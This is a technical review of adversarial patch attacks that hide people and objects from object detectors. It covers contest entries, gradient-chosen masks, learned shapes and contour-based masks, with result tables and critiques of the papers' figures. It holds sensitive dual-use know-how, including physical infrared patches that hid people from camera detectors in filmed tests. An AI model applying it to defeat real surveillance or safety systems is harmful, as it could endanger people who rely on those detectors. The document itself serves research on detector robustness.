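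*CAAP* (2026), a study of attacks on palmprint recognition, compares a square, circle, triangle and cross on three models. The cross worked consistently well, the triangle was competitive, and the square was noticeably weaker on one model. Both the cross and the square worked best at the centre. The short side of each arm of the cross is a quarter of the long side, which makes it much thicker than Bao's probably was, and palmprint recognisers don't have thousands of candidate boxes to suppress. Because of these differences, the result supports using a cross more than it supports the explanation of why a cross works.

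### Why two-stage detectors resist better

The contest entrants attributed Faster R-CNN's greater resistance to its many proposals, its fine feature map and pooling, or its lower confidence threshold. The later shape comparison used a threshold of 0.5 for Faster R-CNN and all three one-stage detectors. Under the 2 by 2 grid, Faster R-CNN still found 28.3% of the people, while the one-stage detectors found between 0.2% and 5.3%. So the lower threshold can't be the whole cause of the gap in the contest, though it may have widened it.

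In the contour study, Zhang and colleagues suggest that redundant proposals and the small feature map pooled for each one may neutralise the changes. Bao gives a similar explanation, as do Wu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the number of proposals or the pooling separately. In Mask R-CNN, which is also a two-stage detector, replacing the convolutional backbone with a Swin Transformer raised the share of people found under the grid from 32.9% to 41.0%. They attribute this to the transformer's wider receptive field, which lets the detector use more of the surroundings.

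### Images that fixed shapes don't fit

The scheme needs one region per object, so the limit of ten regions leaves some objects uncovered when an image has more than ten separate ones. With fifteen objects and one box around each, ten crosses that each hide only their own object remove two thirds of the boxes, which limits the score to 1.33. Joining some of the crosses would avoid this. For example, five bridges of 40 pixels each would turn fifteen crosses into ten regions, adding 200 pixels and lowering the score by only 0.04. Neither Bao nor Wu and colleagues give a rule for images with more than ten objects.

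An attacker can reach the pixel limit before the region limit. A grid of two horizontal and two vertical lines, each 200 pixels long and one pixel thick, has 796 pixels. Ten such grids exceed the budget by almost 3,000 pixels, so the attacker must use sparser shapes or leave some objects unmodified.

When boxes overlap, the attack can use fewer regions and pixels, because crosses that touch form one region and shared pixels count once. But a shared pixel has only one colour, which has to work against both objects. The centre of a box may also lie outside its object. If a person sits behind a table, the centre of the box around the whole person may lie on the tabletop, and many pixels of a cross placed there fall on the table.

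On very small objects, thin shapes lose most of their advantage over compact blocks. In a box of 12 by 12 pixels, a cross one pixel thick has 23 pixels, about as many as a 5 by 5 block. At a stride of 32, the cross touches an average of 1.7 cells and the block touches 1.3, a ratio of 1.3 compared with 3.0 in the earlier example. The same four-line grid would cover 44 of the box's 144 pixels (31%), so it would no longer be sparse on that object.

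Zhao and colleagues found that patches of one fixed size suited only some images, so they combined several sizes, but each extra pattern requires running another full attack. Bao expected better positions to help more, and suggested using attention or saliency maps to find them.

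## Masks chosen from gradients and joined into few regions

Bao, and Wu and colleagues, drew the same shape on every object. Other attackers used the detectors' gradients to decide which pixels to change. The largest gradients are usually scattered across the image, so these attacks also need a way to gather the chosen pixels into at most ten regions. The table shows how three AnalytiCup entries did this, along with RPAttack, which Huang and colleagues published the year after the contest.

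| Attack | How it ranks pixels | How it forms regions | When it revises the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| HNM-PGD (17th) | Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image | A filter keeps dense clusters | Never, once the colours start to change |
| Efficient Warm Restart (1st) | Gradient of the current image | Lines join the top pixels | At each of about ten restarts |
| Object Hider (7th) | Heatmaps, or a trial attack on each detector | Square patches, thinned to grids | Never, once the patches are in place |
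| RPAttack | Gradients accumulated in small cells | Neighbouring cells form patches | Throughout the attack |

### HNM-PGD keeps the dense parts of a gradient map

HNM-PGD is short for "half-neighbour masked projected gradient descent". Zhang and colleagues make n copies of the image, add different random noise to each, and average the gradients:

S = (1/n) Σ_i ∇L(x + η_i)

where η_i is the noise in copy i. Averaging gives a steadier map than a single gradient, which can change sharply when the image changes a little. A pixel enters the first version of the mask if its value in S exceeds

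mean(S) + φ · std(S)

where std is the standard deviation and φ controls how many pixels pass. If the values followed a normal distribution, φ = 2 would select 2.3% of a contest image, or about 5,690 pixels. Raising φ to 2.1 would select about 4,470, which is within the budget of 5,000.

Taken literally, this rule selects only pixels with large positive values. A pixel with a value of −1.7 falls far below the threshold, although it is as useful to the attack as one with +1.7 because the attacker can darken it. Zhang and colleagues also don't explain how they reduce the three colour values of each pixel to one. Taking absolute values at that step would treat both signs equally, and their program may well do so.

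The selected pixels then go through the half-neighbour filter. A pixel belongs to the new mask if at least half of its neighbours belonged to the old one, whether or not it was marked itself. With a filter 3 pixels wide, each pixel has eight neighbours and needs four. One pass changes the mask on the left into the one on the right:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1        0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 0 0 1        0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0
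0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1        0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 0 0 1        0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 0 0 1        0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1        0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The filter fills the hole in the block because it has eight marked neighbours. It removes the corners, which have only two or three, and the whole line on the right, where no pixel has more than two. The mask shrinks from 21 pixels in two regions to 12 pixels in one, and a second pass would not change it.

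Zhang and colleagues alternate this 3 by 3 filter with a larger one, whose width k they reduce every round. A wide filter removes small clusters. If k is 15, a pixel needs 112 marked neighbours out of 224 to stay, so a solid 10 by 10 block on its own disappears, while the middle of an 11 by 11 block stays. One pass of the 3 by 3 filter can leave isolated pixels, although Zhang and colleagues write that the filter guarantees a mask without them. In a plus of five pixels, for example, the centre has four marked neighbours and stays, while each arm has three and disappears. The centre is then isolated, and only another pass would remove it.

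If the filtered mask still exceeds either limit, the attack raises φ by 0.1 and returns to the thresholding step. As printed, the algorithm does not reset k before a retry. The filtering runs only while k is above 3, so every retry would skip it and use the raw, scattered map. Such a map would meet the limit of ten regions only if φ were so high that very few pixels remained. The examples from Zhang and colleagues have compact patches, so their program probably resets k.

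Once a mask meets both limits, it stays fixed while the masked gradient steps described earlier set the colours. In the three published examples, the patches lie on a horse's eye, a skateboard and a person's body. This suggests that the gradient map locates the objects, but three successful examples aren't enough to tell how often.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the attack on 100 COCO images, with 40 steps per image and different pixel limits. As the limit rose, the score on Faster R-CNN rose too, while the score on YOLOv4 stayed at about 53 out of a possible 200. The contest formula lowers the score when an attack changes more pixels, so the extra pixels may still have removed more boxes on YOLOv4. If the masks used every pixel allowed, a score of 53 would mean that the attack removed about 35% of the boxes with 2,500 pixels and 53% with 5,000.

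For the contest itself, they ran 800 smaller steps on all 1,000 images, tried several budgets and kept the best result for the two known detectors. The final score over four detectors was 2,414.87. They did not report how much of the score came from the longer runs and how much from choosing among budgets.

The half-neighbour filter deletes every line that is one pixel thick, so it would have erased even a perfect cross in the gradient map. This is a drawback because the team concluded after the contest that thin lines work better than blocks.

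### Joining the strongest pixels with lines

Liu and colleagues, who won the contest, select far fewer pixels and join them with lines. Their attack, Efficient Warm Restart (EWR), computes the gradient of the combined loss of both detectors, takes the k pixels with the largest gradient values, and changes them in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats the selection on the altered image and returns the version with the highest score.

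To join the selected pixels, the attack picks one at random and draws a line to the nearest of the others. It then sets the first pixel aside and repeats this with those that remain, until all of them are connected. Liu and colleagues say this minimises the number of changed pixels, but the random order can make the attack change more than necessary. For example, the selected pixels might be at (0, 0), (20, 15) and (41, 0), where the first number is the column and the second is the row. Joining both outer pixels to the middle one takes 42 pixels, the fewest possible. If the attack picks the middle pixel first, it joins it to the left one and sets it aside. It then has to join the two outer pixels directly, for a total of 62. A minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of direct links that connects all the points, would avoid this and is easy to compute for 35 points.

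The attack also adapts k and the length of the lines to each image, based on the image's score on the two known detectors. The maximum score is 4. The second column below gives the number of changed pixels that would produce each score if every box had vanished.

| Score on the known detectors | Changed pixels | k | Longest line the attack will draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.3 | under 1,750 | 10 | 100 pixels |
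| 3 to 3.3 | 1,750 to 2,500 | 20 | 150 pixels |
| Below 3 | over 2,500 | 35 | 500 pixels |

The last limit has no effect if the lines are straight and may run diagonally, because no such line in an image of 500 by 500 pixels is longer than 500 pixels. With k = 10, a single selection gives ten pixels, which would satisfy the region limit without any lines. The gradient determines the end points, but most of the changed pixels come from the lines between them. Ten restarts with k = 35 select at most 350 pixels, so if the attack changes 2,500 pixels in an image, at least 86% of them were added to connect other pixels. This fits the HNM-PGD team's view that the exact location matters less than the shape.

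Liu and colleagues adopted the adaptive rule to improve transfer to the two hidden detectors. They argue that images that need few changed pixels to fool the known detectors are hard to attack on the hidden ones. But for these images they choose a small k and short lines, which would tend to change even fewer pixels, and they don't explain why that should help.

Their ablation, which tests the method with parts added or removed, has four rows. The plus signs are theirs and presumably mean they rounded down.

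| Detectors used for the attack | Parts of the method | Score over four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | Restarts, lines | 2,500+ |
| Faster R-CNN | Restarts, lines | 2,600+ |
| Both | Restarts, lines | 3,560+ |
| Both | Restarts, lines, adaptive k | 3,761+ |

Attacking both detectors instead of one gives by far the largest gain, about 1,000 points. The adaptive rule adds about 200, but this gain may not come from better transfer, because the total combines the scores on known and hidden detectors. If the attack had already removed every box on the two known detectors, changing 500 fewer pixels per image would raise the total by 200 points even if the results on the hidden ones stayed the same.

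Every row includes both the restarts and the lines, so the ablation can't show what either contributes. Running the attack with one pixel selection and the same lines would isolate the effect of the restarts. Joining the same selected pixels by another method, such as HNM-PGD's filter, could isolate the effect of the lines. Each row also gives the score from a single run, although the joining rule is random.

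### Heatmaps and votes in Object Hider

Zhao and colleagues developed two ways to place square patches and compared them in the same contest. One uses a heatmap based on Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of an image influence a classifier's answer. Grad-CAM works on the feature maps inside the network, and weights each map by its average gradient. That average discards the position of the gradient, which is a problem when an image contains several objects. Zhao and colleagues therefore multiply gradient and feature map position by position:

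h_b = max(0, Σ_k (∂y_b/∂A_k) ⊙ A_k)

where y_b is the highest confidence of box b and A_k is the kth feature map of a layer. They then subtract the mean of h_b, divide by its standard deviation, multiply by the square root of the box's area, and add up the results for all boxes and several layers.

Multiplying by the square root of the box's area keeps small objects from dominating the map. Suppose the heat in a 500 by 500 pixel image is constant inside a box and zero elsewhere. After the division by the standard deviation, a 40 by 40 pixel box has a value of 12.5 and a 200 by 200 pixel box has 2.3. Multiplying these by 40 and 200, the square roots of the areas, gives 498 and 458, so the two objects have nearly the same weight. The attack places its patches where the combined and smoothed map is hottest.

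The other method, which they call consensus-based, chooses patches by running a trial attack on each detector. The trial may change the whole image, but its loss includes a penalty on the size of the perturbation P:

J = Σ s_i + ω · ‖P‖²

The sum covers boxes with a confidence s_i above 0.3, and ω sets the strength of the penalty. Because the attack lowers J, it makes large changes only where they lower the confidences enough to outweigh the penalty. On Faster R-CNN, the perturbation spread out too much, so Zhao and colleagues gave a weight of 0.9 to boxes that the detector had reported in the original image and 0.1 to all others. This concentrated the changes on the real objects.

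The attack then selects the n squares where each detector's perturbation is strongest. It normalises these strengths, adds them up across detectors and keeps the n squares with the highest totals. For example, if YOLOv4 gives square A a strength of 0.6 and square B 0.4, while Faster R-CNN gives square C 0.6 and B 0.4, then B has the highest total, 0.8, although neither detector ranks it first. A third detector, EfficientDet, also contributes to the totals. Zhao and colleagues report that even five iterations of the trial attack give a decent result, so selecting the squares takes little computation compared with the attack that follows.

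Solid squares use up the pixel budget quickly, so Zhao and colleagues thin them to grids. They used three degrees of thinning, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and patch sizes of 20, 50 and 70. They don't define the degrees exactly, but if 0.7 means removing 70% of the pixels, the remaining lines would be about six pixels apart. The lines keep each patch connected as one region, whereas separate dots would each count as a region. Ten solid patches of 20 by 20 pixels fit the budget, using 4,000 pixels. Ten patches of 70 by 70 would use 14,700 pixels even after 70% thinning, so at most three of that size fit unless they overlap.

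| | Heatmap | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Basic patches | 1,390 | 1,507 |
| Best of three degrees of thinning | 1,936 | 2,400 |
| Best of three degrees of thinning and three sizes | 2,713 | 3,071 |

The vote scored higher in every row, by 117 points with basic patches and by 358 in the final row. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the vote combines the detectors better and links the choice of patches to the attack. The gain may also come from EfficientDet, which they mention only as part of the vote. A vote between YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN alone would have shown how much EfficientDet added.

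The gains from thinning are harder to interpret, because the lower rows keep the best of several attacks on each image and no row gives the score of a single grid. The scores could also have risen only because the formula rewards using fewer pixels. If a patch that uses the full 5,000 pixels removes just as many boxes after losing 70% of its pixels, its score rises by 70%. The vote's score rose by 59% between the first two rows. Thinning may therefore have reduced the number of pixels without hiding more boxes, and some grids may even have hidden fewer.

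### Why a mask chosen at the start goes out of date

Zhao and colleagues replaced the heatmap partly because they saw the sensitive places in an image move during an attack. Similarly, Liu and colleagues used restarts because some objects respond to the attack only after others have started to disappear. In both cases, the gradient of the original image poorly predicts which pixels will matter later.

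One cause is that an attack changes which boxes are still worth attacking. Suppose an attack lowers the highest confidence in the image and can change two pixels. The detector has a confidence threshold of 0.5 and reports two boxes, at 0.9 and 0.8. Changing pixel A lowers the first box by 0.5, changing B lowers it by 0.3, and changing C lowers the second box by 0.4. At the start, the loss depends only on the first box, so A has the largest gradient, B has the second largest, and C has a gradient of zero. A mask fixed at this point contains A and B and leaves the second box at 0.8. If the attacker changes A and then recomputes the gradient, the second box has the highest confidence and C ranks first. Changing A and C lowers both boxes to 0.4, so the detector reports neither.

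With a loss summed over both boxes, the attack would have chosen A and C immediately, but this loss handles redundant pixels poorly. If A and B can each erase the same edge of an object, both rank high at first, but once A has erased the edge, changing B has no further effect. Many steps in a network behave this way, because a feature that is already gone cannot be removed again.

The contest results are consistent with the idea that revising the mask helps. The winner revised its mask and finished above HNM-PGD and Object Hider, which each used gradients to choose a mask once. But the winner also used lines, HNM-PGD used compact blobs, and all three had different losses. The attacks that came second and fourth drew fixed shapes and also beat HNM-PGD and Object Hider, so choosing pixels by gradient was not enough by itself to beat a cross at the centre of each box.

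Object Hider's vote partly solves the problem. Its trial attack changes the image over several iterations, so it can find places that become important only after the first steps. However, the trial makes small changes across the whole image, while the final attack makes large ones in a few squares. The two may put the detector in quite different states, so a square that mattered in the trial can be useless in the final attack.

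### RPAttack adds and removes pixels during the attack

RPAttack responds to the same problem by letting the mask change in both directions. Huang and colleagues argue that earlier patch attacks on detectors changed much larger areas than they needed to, so the method searches for the important pixels and gradually discards the rest:

1. Divide the image into small cells and start with those that have the largest accumulated gradients.
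2. Change the colours inside the current mask with gradient steps on both detectors.
3. Every 100 iterations, add patches if the detectors still report boxes.
4. While the attack runs, restore pixels that contribute little to it.
5. At the end, try to remove further points from the mask.

With a limit of 2,000 iterations, step 3 can add patches about 20 times. The attack adds them only when the first cells fail, so an easy image may never need any. In the two-box example above, the attack could start with A and then add C if the second box is still present after 100 iterations.

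Steps 4 and 5 resemble Carlini and Wagner's elimination method for classifiers, but RPAttack can correct for a mistaken removal by adding new patches while any box remains. Removing a pixel can split a region, so an attack that already uses all ten regions can safely remove only pixels that don't cause a split.

Huang and colleagues also want the attack to stop concentrating on a detector it has already defeated. As noted earlier, their printed weight for each detector, max(1, D_i(x*) − D_i(x)), nearly always equals 1. Reversing the subtraction would not fix the formula. Suppose both detectors found five objects in the original image, and after some steps YOLOv4 still finds one and Faster R-CNN four. The reversed formula gives YOLOv4 a weight of 4 and Faster R-CNN a weight of 1, so the attack would concentrate on the detector it has almost defeated. Weighting each detector by the number of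 objects it still finds, with a minimum of 1, would give the weights the method needs, 1 for YOLOv4 and 4 for Faster R-CNN. The published program may use something like this instead of the printed formula.

### Learning the mask and the texture together

The four attacks above choose pixels and colour them in separate steps, either alternating between the two or doing one after the other. Gradient descent can also adjust both at once if the attacker describes the mask with numbers that vary smoothly. Most early work of this kind targeted classifiers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) traces it from patches fixed at a corner or the centre to methods that move the patch by gradient descent or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It criticises earlier work for testing only a few images or a sparse set of positions.

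*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) attacks detectors with a mask built from rectangles. If a rectangle has sharp edges, moving an edge by a tenth of a pixel changes nothing and gives no gradient, as with a mask of zeros and ones. The mask therefore falls gradually from 1 to 0 at the edges. If it falls over four pixels, moving the edge outward by one pixel raises the mask by 0.25 at each of four pixels along every row the edge crosses. The gradient at those pixels shows whether the move helps the attack.

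The attack, LDAP (Low-Detectable Adversarial Patch), lowers the sum

L_attack(x + t ⊙ M) + λ₁ · L_area(M) + λ₂ · L_texture(t)

where L_area penalises large masks, L_texture penalises colours that don't match the surroundings, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. A plain upright rectangle needs only four numbers for its position and size, so ten of them need 40, compared with 250,000 entries for a free mask on a contest image. Ten rectangles also form at most ten regions, however they overlap. This gives the attacker a simple way to satisfy the region limit, although Zhu and colleagues had a different goal, which was to avoid programs that look for patches.

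The soft edges use more of a pixel budget, because a faint change at the edge counts as much as a strong one in the middle. A rectangle of 10 by 10 pixels with a fringe two pixels wide on every side can change 196 pixels instead of 100. An attacker with a strict budget would have to sharpen the edges at the end and check that the attack still worked.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the choice of loss affects the search for positions. If the loss follows only the box with the highest confidence, it keeps switching between boxes and pulls the rectangles in different directions. Counting all boxes around the object equally leads to poor positions, because many of those boxes are badly placed. Their loss therefore weights each box by its IoU with the object. They tested the attack on Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, SSD and YOLOv3, and report that one-stage detectors need smaller patches. Besides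 achieving the goal of the AnalytiCup, the attack can mislabel objects and shift their boxes. In the published examples, a person is labelled a "teddy bear" and a car's box moves.

*Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023) learns a free mask without choosing rectangles first. The attack hides people from infrared cameras with pieces of aerogel, an insulating material that looks almost uniformly dark to them, so it adjusts only the mask and not the texture. It gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 and adds two terms to the loss. One keeps the mask small and pushes its larger values toward 1, and the other rewards marked pixels whose neighbours are also marked. The attack also multiplies the gradient by a blurred copy of the current mask, so pixels near an existing patch change fastest. This has a similar effect to the half-neighbour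 filter but acts at every step.

The results on a YOLOv3 detector retrained for infrared images show what compactness costs:

| Loss | Success rate | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 100% | 0.006 |
| With the penalty on size and intermediate values | 99.6% | 0.043 |
| With the reward for marked neighbours as well | 93.6% | 0.465 |

Gathering the pixels into shapes that someone can cut out lowered the success rate by 6.4 percentage points, and the reward for neighbours caused nearly all of that drop. The aggregation values can't come from the printed formula, whose maximum is 24/56, or 0.43, reached only when almost the whole image is marked. The masks in the published example become more compact with each added term, so the values are probably in the right order.

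The success rate fell to 59.7% when the learned shape was put at random places, and to 54.2% when other shapes, such as squares and triangles, were put at the learned place. With neither the learned shape nor the learned place, it was zero. Location matters much more here than the HNM-PGD team's review suggests, probably because an attacker who can choose any colours can adapt the texture to a poor position, while one using a sheet of aerogel can't.

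Wei and colleagues also cut out the patches and filmed people wearing them. At 4 metres, the patch hid a standing person from the detector in 94.7% of video frames from the front and 83.4% from 30 degrees to the side. At 6 metres, the rate was 77.3%. In a test on aerial views of vehicles with a two-stage detector, the attack succeeded in 696 of 750 frames.

More recent work often separates shape and texture again. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025), a single patch has to fool an infrared camera's detector with its shape and an ordinary camera's detector with its colours. The attack first optimises a polygon against the infrared detector by changing the number of corners and their distance and direction from the centre. It then fixes that shape and optimises the texture against the ordinary camera's detector. This order makes sense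 because colour hardly affects the infrared image. But the attack chooses the shape without using the ordinary camera's detector, so the shape may work poorly against it.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, an attack that searches for a patch's place, texture and size together without gradients. It uses only the boxes and confidences that the detector returns. At each iteration, it chooses a place for a square patch based on the kinds of places that worked before. It then tries random variations of the texture there and shifts the texture toward those that lowered the confidence most. If the attack stops improving, it enlarges the patch.

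An attack counts as successful if the confidence of the image's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. This is easier than hiding every object, because objects of other classes may remain. The table compares the standard method with a version that chooses places without using their features, and with one that always uses a 160 by 160 pixel patch. The percentages in brackets are the median share of the image that the patch covers.

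| Version | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.5% (8.3%) | 89.7% (0.9%) | 59.1% (8.3%) |
| No features of the place | 78.9% (8.3%) | 89.6% (1.3%) | 61.3% (8.3%) |
| Fixed size | 71.1% (14.8%) | 79.6% (14.8%) | 55.4% (14.8%) |

YOLOS, a transformer detector, resisted best. On all three detectors, letting the patch grow gave more successes with smaller patches. This may be partly because a small patch has fewer colour values to find by trial and error (4,800 for 40 by 40 pixels, compared with 76,800 for 160 by 160). Using the features of each location, including its overlap with the nearest object, made no clear difference. Location may still matter, because the version without these features also tries different locations.

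MohajerAnsari and colleagues' figures for Faster R-CNN seem inconsistent. They report that nearly 90% of attacks succeeded, and each success requires confidence to fall by at least 0.25, yet they give the typical fall as only 0.075. For YOLOv5, they give the median number of queries as 49 in the text but 1,079 in the table. Even if the success rates are right, the attacks used a median patch covering 8.3% of the image, which is four times the AnalytiCup's pixel budget.

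Some current attacks don't search for a location. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) places its patch at the centre of every object that two known detectors find, much as Bao did with his crosses, and optimises only the texture. During training it also cuts out parts of the patch so that the attack doesn't depend on a few particular pixels.

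## Masks that follow the outline of an object

Adversarial Semantic Contour (ASC), an attack that Zhang and colleagues presented in 2023, takes its mask from the object's outline and changes pixels along it. By contrast, a cross at the centre of a box ignores the object's shape, and a mask built from gradients can go out of date as the attack proceeds. The fixed version of ASC optimises only the colours on the outline. If the detector still finds the object, a sampled version tries other pixels nearby.

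The idea comes from a 2010 paper by Alexe and colleagues, who listed a closed boundary among the properties that distinguish an object from its background. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that detectors of very different designs would all have learned to use that boundary.

### The outline as a prior

ASC looks for the mask M and texture t that maximise

log p(ȳ | M, t) + log p(M), subject to Σ M_i ≤ N₀

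where ȳ is the wrong output the attacker wants, such as "background" in place of "person", and N₀ is the pixel budget. The first term measures how strongly the detector favours ȳ once the attacker has changed the image. The second is a prior, which gives each mask a probability before the attack begins. The solution is a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable combination of mask and texture when both terms count.

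The same formula describes earlier attacks, with different priors. If every mask is equally probable, log p(M) is constant and the attacker has to search all masks within the budget, as PGD₀ and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack do. If the prior puts all the probability on one mask, such as a grid, the attacker only has to optimise the texture.

ASC's prior lies between these two. It describes the mask by a set of parameters θ with a normal distribution centred on the extracted outline θ₀. The logarithm of this distribution is −½‖θ − θ₀‖² plus a constant, so its gradient is θ₀ − θ, and a step of size β becomes

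θ ← θ + β(∇ log p(ȳ | θ, t) + θ₀ − θ)

A parameter that has moved 4 units from its starting value is pulled back with a strength of 4 units, and it stays there only if the detector's gradient pushes it away equally hard.

The experiments don't use this step, because turning θ into a mask of zeros and ones blocks the gradient. Zhang and colleagues draw random pixels around the outline instead. An earlier workshop paper by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Semantic Contour for Object Detection*, describes a procedure that samples a new set of pixels near the current one, optimises its colours, and uses the result to decide whether to keep the new set. This is a random search that starts from the outline. Its results support the outline as a good starting point, but they don't test the MAP estimate. Neither paper gives the number of samples or their distance from the outline.

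### Extracting and colouring the outline

For people, Zhang and colleagues use a part-segmentation network, which marks the head, torso, arms and legs separately. For other objects, they use the segmentations that come with the dataset. They then erode each segmentation mask, which removes its outermost layer of pixels, and use that layer as the outline. An attacker with only a few images could draw the outlines by hand.

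The outline of a person therefore includes lines inside the body, such as where an arm crosses the torso, as well as the boundary between the person and the background. This affects which conclusions the results can support.

The budget in the COCO tests was 5% of the object's area. A square outline one pixel thick fits that budget only if the square is at least 79 pixels wide, and most real objects have a longer outline than a square of the same area. The papers don't explain what happens with smaller objects. In the tests on driving scenes, where distant people and cars are often small, the budget was 10%, which is enough to outline a square at least 39 pixels wide.

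Gradient steps then set the colours. The 2023 formula clips t between 0 and 1 and adds it to the image, so the attack as printed could only brighten pixels. The workshop version replaces the marked pixels with t, which makes the clipping correct, and the program presumably does the same.

The attack in the workshop version increases the loss −Σ log p_i, where p_i is the objectness score of box i and the sum covers only boxes whose IoU with the target exceeds 0.5. It therefore has to hide only one object, while the AnalytiCup entries had to hide every object in the image. Like the unfiltered logarithm discussed earlier, this loss gives the most weight to boxes that already score low.

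### Where a change does the most damage

Zhang and colleagues tested the prior on 500 images by attacking one small area at a time. For each area, they optimised a texture and recorded how much it raised log p(ȳ). They then rescaled the gains within each image so that the least useful area scored 0% and the most useful 100%. The table gives the average scores and the outline's lead over the interior in percentage points.

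| Detector | Outside | Inside | Outline | Lead over inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 7.64 | 23.58 | 25.75 | 2.17 |
| YOLOv3 | 8.67 | 30.72 | 31.05 | 0.33 |
| YOLOX | 9.16 | 18.48 | 21.72 | 3.24 |
| Faster R-CNN | 11.49 | 23.46 | 26.77 | 3.31 |
| Mask R-CNN | 11.61 | 22.76 | 27.00 | 4.24 |
| Mask R-CNN with Swin | 10.06 | 17.72 | 22.68 | 4.96 |
| DETR | 9.38 | 11.95 | 14.85 | 2.90 |
| DAB-DETR | 11.65 | 15.98 | 19.03 | 3.05 |
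| Deformable DETR | 9.33 | 19.64 | 23.95 | 4.31 |

The outline mask performed best on all nine detectors, but its lead on YOLOv3 was negligible. The large difference was between masks on the object and masks on its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues give no measure of spread, so it's hard to say how reliable the smaller leads are.

The rescaling also makes the detectors hard to compare. If four areas have gains of 0, 1, 2 and 10, they score 0%, 10%, 20% and 100%, so one very effective area lowers the others' scores. DETR's low averages might mean only that a few areas are much more effective than the rest. The test also changes one area at a time, so it can't show that a long thin line along the edge works better than an equally long line elsewhere.

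### Results on 1,000 people

The main experiment, the earlier comparison of shapes on 1,000 people, compared complete masks and also included the outline and the scattered attacks. A detection counts if its box has an IoU above 0.5 with the person and its confidence is above 0.5 (0.3 for DAB-DETR and Deformable DETR). The table gives the detection rate after the attack, in percent.

| Detector | No attack | Square patch | 2 by 2 grid | Fixed outline | Carlini–Wagner L0 | PGD₀ | Sampled outline |
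|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 95.6 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 92.1 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| YOLOX | 99.4 | 25.2 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 85.0 | 28.3 | 9.7 | 13.1 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 98.9 | 88.7 | 32.9 | 10.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Mask R-CNN with Swin | 99.6 | 81.7 | 41.0 | 24.4 | 29.4 | 22.4 | 10.7 |
| DETR | 99.6 | 94.5 | 75.3 | 25.3 | 46.6 | 21.8 | 5.2 |
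| DAB-DETR | 98.5 | 74.7 | 18.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 97.3 | 67.1 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

On eight of the nine detectors, the fixed outline beat all five fixed patterns, including the three from the earlier comparison that are not in this table. In a test of speed, the loss also fell fastest with the outline on those eight. The exception both times was YOLOv3, on which outline areas also had almost no lead over the interior.

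More surprisingly, the fixed outline did about as well as the scattered attacks, which could put their pixels anywhere. It left fewer people detected than PGD₀ on four detectors and more on five. On Faster R-CNN the difference is nine people in 1,000, which could easily be chance. This is the study's most useful result for an attacker who must keep the pixels connected.

The strip pattern is the best control for the outline. It comes from the same part segmentation but runs along the middle of each body part, and it left more people detected than the outline did on all nine detectors, for example 47.9% compared with 25.3% on DETR. Following the body is not enough to explain the outline's success. But the two edges of an arm are together about twice as long as its midline, so with equal pixel counts the strip has to be thicker, which could also explain its weaker result because thin lines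 work better than thick shapes. Neither paper reports a test that shrinks the outline slightly towards the object's centre, which would move it off the edge while barely changing its length or thickness.

The size of the outline's lead also depends on how the researchers count the pixel budget. In the 2023 paper, every fixed pattern had as many pixels as the outline on the same object. In the 2021 paper, the other patterns had at least as many, and they did much better than in 2023. On Faster R-CNN, the 2021 square left 70.6% of people detected and the 2021 grid left 12.7%. The outline's results were the same in both papers, so the fixed outline's lead over the grid was 18.6 percentage points in 2023 but only 3.0 in 2021. On SSD, the 2021 grid beat the fixed outline, leaving 0.3% of people detected compared with 1.1%.

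Many outlines probably used well under 5% of the object, and the other patterns in 2021 probably used more of the pixel budget. The later comparison shows which shape is more effective for a given number of pixels, while the earlier one is more relevant to an attacker who can use the whole budget. The outline's advantage does grow when the budget is smaller. With a budget of 3.5% in the workshop paper, Faster R-CNN still detected 24.6% of people with the grid and 13.4% with the fixed outline.

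### What the sampled version gives up

Sampling lowered the detection rate on DETR from 25.3% to 5.2%, a fall of 20.1 points (the paper's text gives 10.1, which doesn't match its table). But it also scatters the pixels, so ASC loses much of its appeal under a region limit. If the attack spreads 600 pixels at random over a band ten pixels wide around a person's 516-pixel outline, it marks about 12% of the band, and each marked pixel has a probability of about 0.37 of having no marked neighbour. The result is more than 200 single-pixel regions, while the AnalytiCup allows only ten regions in total.

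The sampled version's result also combines two rounds of attack. Sampling runs only on the people whom the fixed outline failed to hide, and a success in either round counts. On Faster R-CNN, the fixed outline left 97 people detected, and sampling hid 77 of them, leaving 20. PGD₀ left 88. A second run of PGD₀ from a new starting point would have to hide 68 of those to match the final result, and Zhang and colleagues don't report trying one. A combined result shouldn't be compared with a single run of each competitor, though combining attacks is legitimate when the aim is to find a detector's weakest point. The standard test for classifiers in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, for example, counts an image as broken if any of three attacks breaks it.

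Those competing attacks date from 2017 and 2019. Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD has since beaten PGD₀ on classifiers, but it didn't exist when Zhang and colleagues ran their tests. It is still unknown whether masks that follow an object's outline work better against detectors than a stronger attack that scatters its pixels.

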